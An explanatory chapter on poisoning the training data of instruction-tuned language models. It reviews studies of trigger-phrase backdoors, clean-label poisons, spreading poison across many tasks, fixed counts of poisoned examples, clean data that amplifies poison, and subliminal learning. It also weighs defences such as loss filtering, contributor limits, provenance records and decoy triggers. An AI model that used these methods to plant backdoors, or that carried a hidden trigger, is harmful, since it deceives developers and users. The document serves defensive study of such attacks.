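Users usually control only the prompts. In chat logs such as WildChat, though, their messages largely determine what the model writes in reply.

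The host of a dataset, or anyone with access to the author's account, can replace a file after other people have reviewed it. A developer can detect this by recording the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and comparing it with the hash of each later download. A match shows only that the file has not changed, so the check helps only if the first version was clean.

Suppliers of teacher models may want to corrupt training data to stop others from copying their models. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences against copying, including one in which the supplier gives plausible but wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts. Suppliers have a reason not to do this, since paying customers would get the wrong answers too. A supplier can also pass on a teacher's traits by accident through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up those traits from responses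 that look unrelated to them.

### One hundred poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how widely a few poisoned examples can affect a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned T5 models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about detecting toxic comments. Five of the ten datasets contained a total of 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of all the training data. These examples were intended to make the model judge any text containing the trigger phrase "James Bond" favourably.

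The test used thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data, four on sentiment and nine on hate speech, attacks on people's identity and similar content. The researchers inserted the trigger phrase into texts that deserved a negative label and counted how often the model gave a positive one. The 3-billion-parameter model did so 92.8% of the time. For example, a threat against people who like James Bond films could pass as harmless. Accuracy on ordinary text did not change, so the developer would not have noticed the problem in the usual tests.

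Many of these poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might notice. Wan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with poisoned examples whose labels were all correct. The model got 55.6% of the test texts wrong with 100 of these examples and 77.6% wrong with 400. Neither checking every label nor having contractors write the labels would have stopped this attack, so an attacker who controls only the prompts is still a concern.

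Other phrases worked too, including "this talentless actor", which the model came to treat as praise. The researchers could also reverse the effect, making "James Bond" count against a text, with a misclassification rate of 81%.

The experiment was small by current standards, with about 5,000 training examples and ten passes over them. The thirteen test tasks were new to the model, but they closely resembled the training tasks.

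### Why the damage spreads to other tasks

A second experiment covered a much wider range of tasks. Wan and colleagues trained on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested on 119 others, including title generation and question rewriting. This time the aim was to make the model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained them:

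| Training tasks with poisoned examples | Average drop in score when the phrase appears, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the training run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 |

The unpoisoned model also lost 8.1 points, because inserting a name can make the reference answer wrong. Poisoning two tasks with 378 examples each did almost no damage beyond that, while poisoning 36 tasks with 21 examples each did a great deal. The poisoned model often produced only a character or two where the unpoisoned one wrote a full answer. When the phrase was absent, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one, 47.4 against 46.2.

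Poisoned examples can affect tasks outside the training data through the same transfer that makes instruction tuning useful. If the examples all come from two tasks, the model can fit them with a rule about those tasks, which has no effect elsewhere. When they are spread across 36 tasks with different instructions, the trigger phrase is what they have in common, so a rule about the phrase fits them best, and the model then applies that rule to tasks it has never seen. FLAN's scores on held-out tasks rose with the number of training clusters for much the same reason. A developer who adds tasks to improve transfer therefore also improves it for any pattern an attacker has spread across them.

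The result also suggests that a contributor who writes a few examples for each of many tasks may be more dangerous than one who writes hundreds for a single task. The first contributor is also harder to notice in any single dataset.

### Model size and training method

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in their first experiment but less vulnerable in their second. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. They suggest that larger models transfer poisoned information between tasks more effectively. The effect levelled off at 11 billion parameters because the 3-billion model was already close to the maximum. In the second experiment, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on average and the largest lost 25.0.

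Newer models show no clear trend either way. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The planted behaviour appeared whenever a model did a certain task, without a trigger phrase. For instance, its poems kept mentioning a particular country. Each training set had 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 other tasks.

The planted content appeared in 38.8% of the poems on average, across all twelve models and 16 versions of the attack. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for eleven of the twelve. After the researchers accounted for the attack's design, model size had a correlation of only 0.05 with success, which could easily be chance. The planted content appeared in about 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point.

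The 38.8% average is for the most vulnerable of the study's three writing tasks. The other two averaged 22.0% and 12.3%. Long responses were harder to affect than short ones. The effects of the poisoned examples were mostly limited to the task they were written for, which fits Wan's finding that poisoned examples confined to a couple of tasks do little damage to other tasks.

Two ordinary training choices made poisoning much less successful. Sun and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7% by computing the loss on the prompt tokens as well as the response. This change is easy to make, though its effect on answer quality varies. Training all the weights had a still larger effect, with an average success rate of 4.7%, compared with 43.1% when training a LoRA adapter. The researchers suggest that the poison has more relative influence in LoRA training because there are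 few trainable parameters.

However, full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. Wan's models were trained without adapters and were highly vulnerable. Their training data had a similar share of poisoned examples, but they were trained on it for more passes. Sun's team used one learning rate for each method, so part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly each model learned its training data.

### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

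Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples in a dataset matters much more than their share of it. If the share were what mattered, large datasets would be fairly safe, because an attacker who needed to control 1% of the data would have to supply 10,000 examples out of a million, compared with 10 out of 1,000.

They first tested this in pretraining, with 72 training runs on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of them were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

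Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the extra clean data had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. They found the same when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger phrase, the models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on ordinary tests.

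A likely reason is that clean examples seldom contain the trigger phrase. Each poisoned example trains the model towards the bad behaviour when the phrase appears, and training on unrelated examples, such as translations or recipes, does little to reverse this. Larger datasets may therefore be easier to attack, since they offer more places to insert the same number of poisoned examples.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks meant to make the tuned model reveal examples that other contributors supplied. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim recovery stayed between about 6% and 7.5% in two pairings of model and dataset as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

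Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether poison from pretraining survives the SFT and preference training that a real assistant goes through. In one of their pretraining experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The number of poisoned samples needed was near-constant in the experiments where they varied the data, but it may differ for another behaviour, model or learning rate.

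### When clean data makes it worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data. One experiment used outdated American bird names. Training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. In the poisoned examples, a user called Michael asked the model to name a bird and received an outdated name. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users received current names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

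The same pattern appeared with subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training time does not explain the change, because equally long training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect.

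The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is about what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned bird examples, three things always occur together: a question about birds, the name Michael and an old-fashioned answer. The model can attribute the old-fashioned answer to the question, in which case its behaviour elsewhere barely changes. The clean examples contain the same question with a modern answer, which leaves the name as the only feature that fits. They put this into a simple formula:

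L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the name appears, nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The numbers a and c represent the model's tendency to stay unchanged, and c is much larger than a because a change tied to a single name is harder to make than one tied to a whole type of request.

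Clarke and colleagues chose the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. These figures resemble the results of the German experiment, but the match is not evidence for the formula because the constants are only illustrative. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

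A third experiment, closer to a real safety problem, used poisoned examples in which an assistant satisfied a grading rule without doing the task properly, under a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the untuned Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when they made up 20% of a mixture with clean answers to similar tasks. When the clean answers were replaced with Alpaca's general instructions, the rate was 9.7%, and with school mathematics it was 6.0%. These differences are modest, and each figure is an average of the highest rates from only three runs.

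Clean data can weaken an attack. In the German experiment, replacing all the ordinary number lists with Alpaca's instructions reduced the rate to zero. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer. Their own experiments used small models and mostly LoRA, so the size of the effect in a large mixture is unknown.

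A contributed dataset can look harmless when tested alone and still cause trouble in the full mixture, so developers have to test the whole mixture with and without it. Even then, the test can miss a behaviour that depends on a phrase nobody thinks to try. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its own template or tags, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

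### Whether it has happened

Some of the clearest real-world evidence concerns pretraining data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk, and DFRLab believes it is meant to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

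Most of the Pravda articles are too recent to be in the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, the base model in the study. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages of articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

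This shows that state propaganda reached the training data of a major model, but not that anyone changed how an assistant answers questions. A model can recite a memorised article without asserting its claims to a user, and RT may have written the article for human readers. DFRLab expects the Pravda material to skew future answers but did not measure this.

Lakera, which sells AI security products, lists a case from January 2025 in which hidden instructions in code on GitHub reportedly made a fine-tuned DeepSeek model respond to a trigger phrase. This is weak evidence because it is a vendor's second-hand account. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who urge people to publish misleading material for models to absorb. It shows that some people want to corrupt models, but it gives no evidence that they have succeeded, and it notes that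 AI companies filter their data.

A lack of confirmed attacks would not be very reassuring, because a successful attack leaves ordinary test scores unchanged and developers of closed models have little reason to disclose any they find.

### Filtering and stopping early

Defences can act before, during or after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that those acting during or after training generally need access to the model's internals. A company that fine-tunes a model through another firm's service may therefore be limited to filtering its data.

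Wan and colleagues tested three simple defences on the 3-billion-parameter model from their first experiment, with 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples:

| Defence | Negative texts misclassified when the phrase appears | Loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0 |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5 |
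| Use one tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0 |

Filtering by loss relies on the model predicting poisoned examples poorly, as it would a hateful comment with a friendly label. Removing 6.3% of the training set caught half of the poisoned examples. In a set of about 5,000, that means discarding roughly 265 harmless examples to remove 50 poisoned ones. The harmless ones are likely to include unusual requests and rare subjects, which a developer may particularly want to keep.

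How well the filtering works also depends on how long the model has trained. The figures above come from a model trained for two epochs. After six epochs it had learned the poisoned examples too, and catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data, compared with 22.4% for a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best point at which to filter. The method also relies on the attacker not having made the poisoned examples look ordinary, and Wan and colleagues report filtering results only for wrongly labelled ones.

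Stopping training early works because the model learned ordinary tasks faster than it learned the poison. It can fail if the attacker has enough examples to have an effect in one or two epochs, and Souly's fine-tuning attacks succeeded with a single epoch. Many current recipes use only two or three epochs, so they may already have some of this protection and have little room to stop sooner.

These drawbacks affect every training run, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection against an attack that may never happen.

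### Limits on each contributor

OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT. Such a limit keeps the data varied, but it is too high to stop an attack with 100 examples, the size Wan and colleagues studied, because one account could supply them all. With a limit of 10 prompts per user, the attacker would need ten accounts.

The defence therefore assumes that attackers cannot easily create accounts or recruit helpers. This assumption is most realistic when contributors are verified contractors. It is a poor one for a free service like WildChat's, which required no account.

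Souly's results suggest limiting each contributor to a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage of the data. A 0.1% cap allows one person 10 examples in a set of 10,000, but 10,000 in a set of 10 million. Wan's second experiment suggests also limiting how many tasks each person can contribute to. Neither team tested such rules, so these are inferences from how the attacks behaved.

When a developer gives a small source more weight, training repeats its examples. Wan and colleagues found that poisoned examples had more effect as the number of epochs rose, so a contributor to a small, heavily weighted source may have far more influence than one would expect from the number of examples they contributed. It makes sense to limit each person's contribution after setting the mixture, by counting how many times their examples will appear in training.

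Strict limits on how much each person can contribute also penalise the most committed volunteers. A limit that made Aya safer could have removed most of its Sindhi data, because that language had only one active contributor. In such cases, having a second speaker review the work may be better than discarding it.

### Records of where examples came from

A provenance record lists who made an example, when, from what source, with which model if any, and under what licence. It helps developers clean up after poisoning, though it doesn't prevent it. If a reviewer finds one planted example, the developer can remove everything from the same contributor and retrain the model. Without a record, the developer can only search for similar text, which may miss other planted examples.

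Public datasets often lack even basic records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that traces the sources, creators and licences of training data. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong. The audit was about legal and ethical use, not attacks, but if a site's licence information is unreliable, a developer should not expect the site to show who wrote each example.

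Records are also hard to keep as data passes between projects. A film review might start in an academic dataset, go through a volunteer's template into a larger collection, and then serve as a prompt for a teacher model. The final example depends on at least three parties, and a record that names only the last collection omits the others.

This defence depends on attackers identifying themselves truthfully, or at least continuing to use the same account. An attacker can defeat it by spreading examples over many identities or taking over a trusted author's account. Records work best alongside contributor limits, which rely on the same information.

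### Training with the developer's own triggers

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a defence that doesn't require the developer to find the poisoned examples. It has two stages:

1. The developer adds four made-up trigger phrases to the training data, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a meaningless string of words. The model trains on this data along with whatever the attacker has planted.
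2. The developer trains the model again on 128 clean examples that someone has checked by hand, with and without the made-up phrases. The model learns to answer normally in both cases.

The developer hopes the model will learn to treat the attacker's unknown phrase like the developer's known ones, so that unlearning the known ones also weakens the unknown one. Kim and Lee found some evidence that the model does treat them alike. After the first stage, the developer's phrases sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour and vice versa, and the two kinds of phrase caused partly similar changes in the model's internal states.

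They poisoned 20% of the Alpaca data with one of four kinds of trigger, and measured how often it made the model reply rudely or refuse to answer. These are the ranges across the four triggers for rude replies from Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Rude replies when the trigger appears | Ordinary instructions followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0% to 0.5% | 90.4% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 48.6% to 87.6% | 78.0% to 84.9% |
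| Further training on the 128 clean examples alone | 7.3% to 79.8% | 79.4% to 87.2% |
| Mixing in weights from a clean model | 0% to 59.6% | 85.3% to 87.6% |
| Developer's own triggers | 0% to 0.5% | 76.6% to 81.2% |

With the defence in place, the attack succeeded at most 3.7% of the time in each of the 16 combinations of trigger, behaviour and model that Kim and Lee tested with Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B. However, the defended models followed ordinary instructions about 9 to 14 percentage points less often than a model trained on clean data. Another defence, mixing in weights from a clean model, preserved more accuracy, but it failed badly against one kind of trigger and requires a model that the developer already trusts.

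The attack's success depends heavily on the number of made-up phrases. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time with one phrase, for one kind of trigger. Four phrases reduced its success to 0.5% or less, but with six it succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many phrases teach the model to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. A developer facing an unknown attack can't measure its success, so they can't tell whether four is the right number for a different model.

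The defence assumes a single attacker with one trigger and one conspicuous behaviour, and Kim and Lee did not test it against several attackers at once. Their attacker controlled about 10,000 examples, a hundred times as many as in Wan's first experiment, so it is unclear how well the defence works against a smaller attack. A slight bias towards one company would be harder to detect than rudeness, both for the model that judged the replies and for the developer who checks the 128 examples.
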